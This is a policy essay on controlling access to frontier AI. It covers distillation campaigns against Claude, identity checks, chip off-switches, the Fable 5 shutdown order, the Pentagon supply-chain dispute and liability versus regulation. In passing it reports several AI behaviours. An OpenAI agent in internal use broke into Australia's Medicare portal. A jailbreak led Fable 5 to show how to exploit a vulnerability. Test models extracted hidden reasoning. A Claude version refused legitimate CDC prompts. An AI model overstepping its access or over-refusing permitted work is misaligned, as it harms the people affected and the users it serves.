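The totals average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce without doing anything wrong. The prompts could also look innocent on their own. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with clear reasoning. But Anthropic saw variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

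Anthropic connected the accounts by comparing internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also trained classifiers to recognize prompts designed to make Claude write out its reasoning, which is valuable for training another model. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

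This is much more than a cloud operator could have learned. Anthropic could identify which abilities each company was targeting and, in some cases, which people were involved. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

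But even this campaign, the only one that Anthropic says it caught in progress, reached more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic had the content of every exchange from the start, but needed time to recognize the pattern and trace it to a company. Banning accounts was not enough to end a campaign, because new accounts replaced them.

### The government's account and the companies' replies

Seven months later, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. It described campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". By mid-2026, months after Anthropic published its findings, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens (the small pieces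 of text that models process) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The agencies argue that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. The number of exchanges does not show how much the outputs improved the resulting models, so it cannot settle this. Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. It says that DeepSeek collected material for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in early 2025. The list is therefore not a reliable guide to what went into each model, though this does not undermine the broader accusation.

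DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's allegations against them or to requests for comment when TechInformed covered the story. The White House made a similar accusation in April, which China's embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also complained of distillation by Chinese companies earlier in the year.

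Nobody in the dispute treats distillation itself as improper. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and the three agencies call the technique legitimate and useful. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The American case is about how the Chinese companies got the outputs, allegedly by using false accounts, evading regional bans and breaking the providers' terms.

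Outsiders also have little evidence to check the accusations against. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution but did not publish the underlying logs, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quoted an analyst who warned that beliefs about China's AI rise are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Regulators have the same problem with developers' risk reports, because the company that can observe the most activity also has an interest in how others perceive that activity.

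The advisory recommends that providers look for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, or that reach maximum use as soon as they open. It also proposes subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. An innocent customer flagged by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing why. Finally, it recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers share information, because the Chinese companies deliberately spread their activity among them, much as a customer can split a training run among cloud operators.

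### Who is behind the account?

Resellers make it harder to connect a request with a person. They pool accounts and pass on requests from many customers, so the provider sees the reseller's account and IP address instead of the customer's. The business is fairly open. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants make a living selling access to American models. Anthropic found one network in which a reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic.

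Researchers at the security company Team Cymru studied this market from the outside. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they identified 10,867 relay servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. Seventeen relays in one group sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not confirm distillation because they could not read the prompts. The ratio is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary coding tools also send long files and receive short answers.

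Team Cymru could see users in China and Hong Kong connecting to relays, but not what they asked. Anthropic can read the requests a relay sends it without knowing who sent them to the relay. Combining this information shows more than either company can see alone, and Team Cymru has shared the relays' internet addresses with the affected providers.

A customer's purpose can stay hidden even when the provider knows the customer's name. A request to grade a set of answers could come from a teacher, a company testing its own product or a competitor collecting training data. Someone with a harmful project can divide it into individually harmless questions and ask them through different accounts or providers. Linking accounts helps only if the questions pass through the same provider and have something in common.

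Some business customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after answering. Businesses have good reasons to want these contracts, since their prompts may contain trade secrets or patients' data. A classifier can still check a request as it comes in, but when the provider learns of a new kind of misuse, it can't search old conversations for it. OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach depended on such a search. For these customers, the provider's view of past activity is closer to a cloud operator's.

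### Identity checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to ask some users for identity documents. The checks apply only in certain situations, and the two companies use different triggers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Adults whom its age-prediction system has mistaken for minors | Users of certain capabilities, and users selected by routine integrity, safety or compliance checks |
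| Organizations | Organizations that want API access to advanced models | Organizations selected for business verification |
| Evidence | Physical ID, plus a live selfie for the age check | Physical ID and possibly a live selfie, plus the organization's legal name, address and registration number |

Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI lets one ID document verify only one API organization every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. If a provider applied this rule to every account, a network of 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 documents to verify them all within 90 days. But OpenAI's rule covers API organizations, and the security agencies found that Chinese companies also bought ordinary premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

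Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks "for a few use cases" but does not list them. Huxiu expects checks to become more common as Claude's agents take on more complex tasks, because someone has to be responsible for what an agent does with a bank account or a contract. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts.

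Anthropic's list of required documents does not include proof of who owns an organization, so front companies are a weakness here too. A reseller could also verify its own account and keep serving customers whom the provider never verifies. The checks still make each account more expensive to replace and give investigators a name to start from.

The main objections concern privacy. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy allows the company to collect facial geometry templates, which count as biometric data under laws such as Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Unlike a password, a face is hard to change after a leak. Users have also raised concerns about Persona, the outside company that handles the checks, citing an earlier reported exposure of ID images. TechRadar reported that others worry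 companies will store their data and use it for something else.

Anthropic replies that it does not train models on the data or share it for marketing. Persona keeps the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic says it does not copy them, although its staff can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic may also have to disclose verification data in response to a valid legal demand. Persona also runs OpenAI's age checks and, according to Huxiu, tells OpenAI only that the user is an adult. That is enough to enforce an age limit, but a regulator trying to trace a distillation campaign would need to know who the user is.

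## Who can withdraw access, and how quickly?

Identity checks help a company decide whom to serve, but evidence of misuse often appears only after service has begun, as it did in MiniMax's campaign against Claude. By then the company can only try to take back what it has already provided.

Withdrawing a customer's access by mistake can do much more harm than the lost opportunity from a mistaken refusal, because an innocent customer may have already built a product or a public service on that access. However, a company that can withdraw access later can be less strict when first granting it.

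The layers differ in how fast a withdrawal takes effect, how precisely it hits the intended user, and how long it lasts before that user finds equivalent access:

| Layer | Speed once someone decides | Precision | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | No way to stop a delivered chip today | Can refuse one buyer's next order | The buyer keeps working chips for years |
| Cloud operator | Fast | One account or one service | Lasts until the customer finds another operator |
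| Developer, for its own work | Under a minute at OpenAI | One job | Lasts as long as the developer wants |
| Model API provider | Fast | One account, a network of accounts, or everyone | Weak against people who can open new accounts |

The table assumes that the provider holds the model's weights, since nobody can recall weights that a developer has published.

### After a chip is sold

A seller that learns its chips went to the wrong buyer can end technical support, withhold software updates and refuse further orders. The chips still work with the software already installed, so the buyer mainly loses bug fixes and improvements. Losing future supply is a serious threat to a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but not to a shell company set up for a single purchase.

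Legal penalties are the government's main tool after a sale, and they have grown. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The three settlements Kessler listed concerned chipmaking equipment, chip design software, and microelectronics and automotive software, not AI chips. Kessler also cited the indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to smuggle AI servers.

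A penalty can deter future sales, but it doesn't recover chips already sold. The 2025 penalty total was only about 13% of the $2.5 billion in servers that one Bangkok firm reportedly received. BIS has 299 enforcement positions, 25 of them overseas, and Kessler told Congress that its officials have more cases and leads than they can handle.

### Licenses built into the chip

Chip designers could give someone a way to stop a chip after delivery by making it depend on a license that expires. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for overseeing AI. The most detailed off-switch in the review is a design by James Petrie, which would work roughly as follows:

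1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small security blocks into the chip. Each one controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, and its owner sends this to a licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it returns a license that contains the number and carries a digital signature.
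4. The block checks the signature against a key fixed permanently in the chip, then tops up its allowance. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old license.
5. If no valid license arrives, the allowance reaches zero. The block then shuts off its circuitry, and the chip stops working properly.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In a milder version, a chip with an expired license would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way.

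The length of the license determines how quickly such a system could stop a chip. If each license covered 30 days of full use, a smuggled chip could run for up to 30 days after the authority stopped renewing its license. Daily licenses would allow a much faster cutoff, but a failure at the authority lasting more than a day could then stop every honest customer's chips too.

No working prototype exists for chip off-switches or remote disablement. Ansari rated both as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, for ideas that are technically plausible but unbuilt. The review repeats an earlier estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when Ansari published the review in April 2026, the controls would be in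 wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Older chips would keep working without a license.

Security is another problem, because a smuggler who has the chip can attack it. Spreading the switch over thousands of blocks forces an attacker to defeat many of them, but leaves each block exposed on the chip's surface. A single controller in a tamper-proof enclosure would be easier to protect, but a successful attack on it would disable the whole system.

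Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Whoever issues the licenses could shut down another country's data centers, and few governments would accept this from a rival. Researchers have suggested requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Suspending a cloud customer

A cloud operator can suspend an account, reduce the number of chips the customer may use, or block a particular service, all without new hardware. Ansari classed this kind of control as deployable now, and operators already use it widely, for example against customers who don't pay.

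Suspending a customer's access stops its training run, but the customer doesn't necessarily lose the work. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a developer that stores the latest copy elsewhere can continue on another operator's chips. Suspension is also less precise when the customer has customers of its own. If an operator cut off a developer such as Anthropic, businesses that use Claude could lose service even though they had done nothing wrong.

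Microsoft's dispute over an Israeli military unit illustrates what prompts an operator to act. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

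Microsoft opened a new review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft had examined its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

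The withdrawal was fairly precise, since Microsoft left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place, but it came 50 days after the report. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft knew how much storage the customer used and where, but it learned what the storage was for from journalists with outside sources.

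### Stopping a job and banning an account

A developer can stop its own models faster than anyone else. OpenAI (2026) said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure counts only the time after someone gives the order, so the system would have made no difference during the weeks before OpenAI noticed its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. Halting an agent also does not undo what it has already done on other people's computers.

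Model API providers act against outsiders, who can come back under new names. In a November 2026 post about its campaign against distillation, OpenAI said it bans whole networks of linked accounts at once, which amounts to thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The number of bans rose sharply over the summer. OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less material and make collecting it slower and more expensive.

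That is a more modest goal than keeping them out. Bans lose their effect because distillers can open new accounts, as they did after Anthropic's bans. Each round can also help a network's operators learn which behavior gets accounts caught.

A ban also cannot recover outputs that the customer has already saved. The campaigns against Claude averaged about 700 exchanges per account. If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts after that many exchanges each, their owners would already have about 7 million exchanges to train on. The weekly count of bans is a poor measure of success because it could rise if detection improves or if more people are trying to collect outputs for training.

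OpenAI has also restricted what any account can obtain by showing customers only a summary of its models' reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, six AI models tried to extract the hidden reasoning. Their attempts to get reasoning from the previous turn succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. This restriction lasts longer than a ban because a new account does not get around it. It is also less precise, since honest customers lose the same access. For instance, a programmer who edits an earlier message now loses all the model's reasoning that followed it.

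### The order that shut down Claude Fable

Governments can also order a provider to withdraw access. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

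In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a license before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported this from a copy seen by Bloomberg News.

The order left US citizens free to use the models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that all customers had lost access and a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

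| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce allows a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce ends the license requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

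The partial return of access on June 26 was much more precise than the shutdown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick attached a list of approved organizations to his letter and allowed their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic could apply a list of known organizations, but it could not sort the general public by nationality. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

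The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The administration said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

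Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. It gave the exploit task to eight of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Lutnick's letter didn't give outsiders the details they would need to weigh the government's case against Anthropic's. If Anthropic's test is sound, the order cut off customers' access to one product while other models still had the same ability.

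Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so part of the restriction remained after the order ended.

The order's legal basis is disputed too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreign nationals from everywhere. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States apply only to a "release" of that technology. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code, so the essay argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. A customer sued on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

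### The case against easy revocation

When a system can cut off users quickly, its mistakes also take effect quickly. If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts a week and had linked 1% of them to a network by mistake, about 100 innocent customers would lose access every week, or more than 5,000 a year. The actual error rate could be higher or lower. Banning whole networks makes such mistakes larger, because one false link can affect many accounts.

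Customers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. *Who pulls the plug?*, a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that one government's order can remove a frontier model from every non-US user at a few hours' notice. In the Fable case, American allies lost a tool they had been using for cyber defense. Withdrawing a powerful model to prevent attacks can therefore weaken defenders too, at least until they find a substitute.

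Governments can gain influence over companies by threatening to withdraw access, even if they rarely do so. In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary process through which developers could show models to the government before release. The process looks less voluntary in light of Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next developer take part. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

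Commerce also acted without the review by other departments that an ordinary license application receives. Kessler said the law did not require that review for this kind of letter. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators said the order raised serious concerns about process and transparency, but also warned that the government could not be passive about dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic similarly wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

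### When the customer is the military

The Pentagon has treated a provider's influence over its model as a danger in itself. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The government argued in court that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) put it. Less than a month after that hearing, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off its other customers in a very similar way.

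Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and on August 27 a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that Anthropic had very little control over Claude Gov, the special versions of Claude that the Pentagon used through other companies' platforms. The limits on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the models or block a forbidden use by technical means.

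The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing their views on AI.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader 2018 law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

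The two findings are compatible. Anthropic may be unable to reach a copy the military already runs, yet still decide what the next version will do. Control over future supply gives a chip seller little leverage because old chips remain useful for years. It gives a developer more, since a customer who needs the best available model will want a replacement much sooner.

A new version can also deny a customer something unintentionally. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The California judge found no sign of malice or negligence. Under the appeals court's reading, however, motive would not matter, because the law's application depends on what a company does to its product.

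Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to cover deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If that happens, providers selling to the military will have a reason to give up both their usage limits and any practical means of enforcing them.

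The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude was slower than the Fable shutdown. It gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that a large organization may need months to replace a model it relies on. If a provider or government cuts off such a customer overnight, the customer has no time to arrange a replacement.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had to hear Anthropic before acting against it. The California judge held that Anthropic should have been heard first and that the government had shown no urgency. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear the company's objections afterwards. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was still under way in November (Krumins 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

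## Should oversight come before or after a model exists?

A government that acts before a developer has trained a model doesn't have to take the model away from people who depend on it. But at that stage nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. If the government waits, it will have more evidence about the model's dangers but fewer ways to prevent harm.

### From chip order to harm

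| Stage | What someone can know | What a government can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order | The buyer, and the number and type of chips | The buyer getting the chips |
| Data-center construction | The site, its power supply and its likely computing capacity | The cluster starting work |
| Training | Chip-hours used so far, plus the developer's knowledge of the data and early test results | Completion of the model |
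| Internal use | Full test results, and how the model behaves in real work | Public release |
| Release | How customers use the model | Further access, if the provider still holds the only copies |
| Harm | What went wrong, if someone can trace it | A repeat |

The first two stages give the longest warning but the least information. The same chips could train a dangerous model, serve a harmless chatbot or do both in turn. Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centers contain general-purpose hardware, so a satellite image may not show that a site is for AI. A government can ask the owner instead. While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large AI clusters.

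A model can cause harm while it is still used only inside the company that developed it. This stage can last for months and is easy to overlook because the public cannot see the model. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in internal use. Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 that some risks may be more severe inside the company, where a model could more easily reach private code or even its own weights.

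A developer's most capable model may also never be released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. A rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to Model 2.

To give outsiders a better view of this stage, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These steps are voluntary, so other developers do not have to follow them.

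### Regulation or liability?

A government could also rely on liability, which leaves developers free to build what they like but makes them pay for any harm. The usual alternative is regulation, which sets rules that apply whether or not any harm occurs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

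The case for liability is stronger when companies understand their own activities better than a regulator does, and AI developers clearly know more about their models than governments do. But liability relies on victims noticing the harm. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, suggests that regulation may have the advantage when the state must make an effort to discover the harm and its cause. In the Medicare case, the victim apparently learned of the breach from the company responsible.

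Liability might even discourage developers from looking for dangers, because finding one creates a record that a plaintiff could later use in court. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects and finds this disturbing because society relies on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate before harm occurs.

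The second factor, ability to pay, is the biggest problem for liability in the worst cases. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms larger than that. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion:

- Expected harm to society: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion
- Expected cost to the developer: 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

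A precaution that removed the risk for $1 billion would be a bargain for society, but the developer would save money by skipping it. Noema makes the same point with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and nobody could sue over human extinction.

Noema nevertheless proposes that courts treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite. That would mean strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm it causes, rather than the more common negligence rule, under which it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell shows that a negligence rule doesn't discourage people from doing too much of a risky activity if they do it carefully. Negligence would therefore give a careful AI developer no reason to train fewer dangerous models. Strict liability would give it one, but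 only for harm up to the value of its assets.

A proposal in Lawfare would raise that limit by making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the company at fault could not afford. Each company would then have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. The industry's combined assets would still be finite, and a careful company might have to pay for a reckless one.

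Shavell's remedy for the third factor, the chance that an injurer escapes liability, is to raise damages. If an injurer is liable with probability *q* for harm *h*, damages of *h*/*q* make the expected payment equal to the harm. If victims could trace only one in four AI-assisted cyberattacks to the model involved, the provider would owe four times the damage in each case they did trace. This works for small harms, but for large ones it only makes the provider go bankrupt sooner. It also requires a court to estimate *q*, although nobody knows how many attacks go untraced.

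Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies that may never hurt anyone. Once harm occurs, however, liability is expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that a dollar or more goes to administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulation is cheaper when it covers only the few companies doing the largest training runs than when it covers every business that uses a model.

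On these factors, liability suits ordinary harms that victims can trace and companies can afford, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, while regulation suits rare disasters. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators misjudge risks and injurers escape paying, so each system can partly make up for the other's failures.

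Legal scholars disagree about whether regulation or liability should lead for AI. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability an important but secondary role, partly to fill the gap until meaningful regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil replies that liability should be central because it directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. Weil describes the problem well, but the $5 trillion example shows that liability makes developers bear the cost only if they can pay, and they could not pay for the harms that worry both sides most.

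### Why rules on deployment are not enough

In most industries, regulation focuses on products and their use. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployed AI models too, but give two reasons why such rules alone cannot prevent the most severe harms.

Oversight after a model exists is difficult partly because copies are hard to find. Running one takes relatively few chips, which could be almost anywhere. A developer may publish the weights, or a hacker or employee may steal them. The people who then run the model may be criminals or hostile governments, who are less deterred by legal penalties.

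A model can cause harm far out of proportion to how much it is used. A single user could ask a model to design a new pathogen and then share the design widely. This would take only one copy of the model, and that copy would not need access to anything sensitive. A regulator that watched only the most popular models, or those with access to critical infrastructure, could therefore miss it.

Governments already regulate the inputs to some dangerous technologies for similar reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers chemical weapons and certain chemicals that people can use to make them. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites a related argument by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer that an AI system may be hard to control after someone has developed it, but that this doesn't make its development any harder to regulate.

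The argument about copies is much stronger for some models than others. If a provider keeps the weights secure and serves every request itself, there are no stray copies to find, and the provider can change the safeguards after release. It still has to keep the weights secure for as long as the model is dangerous. The second argument applies even if the weights stay secure, because a single answer to one customer could cause serious harm.

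### The case for waiting

Regulators who act before training have to make decisions about a model that doesn't exist yet, and even its developer may not know what to expect. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted "further transformative capabilities" from coming models but said he didn't know what they would be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them. A regulator could hardly write a specific test for them in advance.

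Regulators tend to use training compute as a rough proxy for risk. AI researcher Sara Hooker rejects this. Ansari quotes her argument that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Sastry and colleagues partly agree. They consider compute a good high-level proxy for the risks of general-purpose frontier models, but not for those of some narrow abilities. A small model trained for a specialized military or biological task could be dangerous with far less training compute.

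A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. If regulators examined all 165 in detail, they would probably spend most of their time on models well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would reduce their workload, but it would also end oversight of models that are no safer than before, just because stronger ones exist.

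Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as one tool among many. Compute correlates with capability, so a threshold can identify the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the finished models can then show which ones need stricter rules. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since the two serve different purposes.

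For general-purpose models, this answers much of Hooker's criticism. A threshold that measures risk poorly can still be useful if crossing it leads to notification and testing rather than a ban. This doesn't help with small specialized models, which would never reach the threshold. Regulators would also face a difficult decision if the tests were inconclusive, as they may be for abilities that nobody knew to test for.

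Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a mistake can be reversed. A regulator loses little by letting a developer finish training before deciding whether customers may use the model, as long as the weights are secure and the developer limits internal use in the meantime. Publishing the weights is different because no later decision can undo it.

### How much warning does billing data give?

For a threshold to give any warning, someone has to notice that a training run is approaching it. Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and the customer's software achieves 40% of that:

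- Speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- Time to 10^25 FLOP: 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- Time to 10^26 FLOP: ten times as long, or about 290 days

The cloud operator can make this estimate from the customer's bill, without inspecting the work. At the same efficiency, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. After ten days the bill would show 2.4 million, so the run could be a third of the way to 10^25. The operator would have nearly three weeks to ask what the customer was doing before the run could reach that level, and more than nine months before it could reach 10^26.

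A larger cluster gives much less warning:

| H100 chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A customer using 100,000 chips could cross the lower threshold long before a monthly bill arrived, and newer, faster chips shorten the time further. For the biggest runs, the reservation is a better signal than the bill because an operator has to set aside that many chips in advance. A rule could require the operator to report any reservation large enough to cross the threshold within, say, three months.

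The operator would still need the customer's explanation, and perhaps a workload classifier, to tell a training run from a large amount of inference.

### Which thresholds are in force?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places additional duties on the model's developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the threshold as in force.

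The American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Britain is developing a code of practice with similar benchmarks, but the code has no legal force.

All three approaches count the compute used in training, and none imposes duties on inference. This was less of a problem when a model's abilities depended mostly on one large training run. Developers now have several other ways to make a model more capable.

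**Inference scaling** means spending more compute on each answer, such as by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 100 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100), and someone who can check the answers can pick it out. This changes neither the model's weights nor its training compute. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference.

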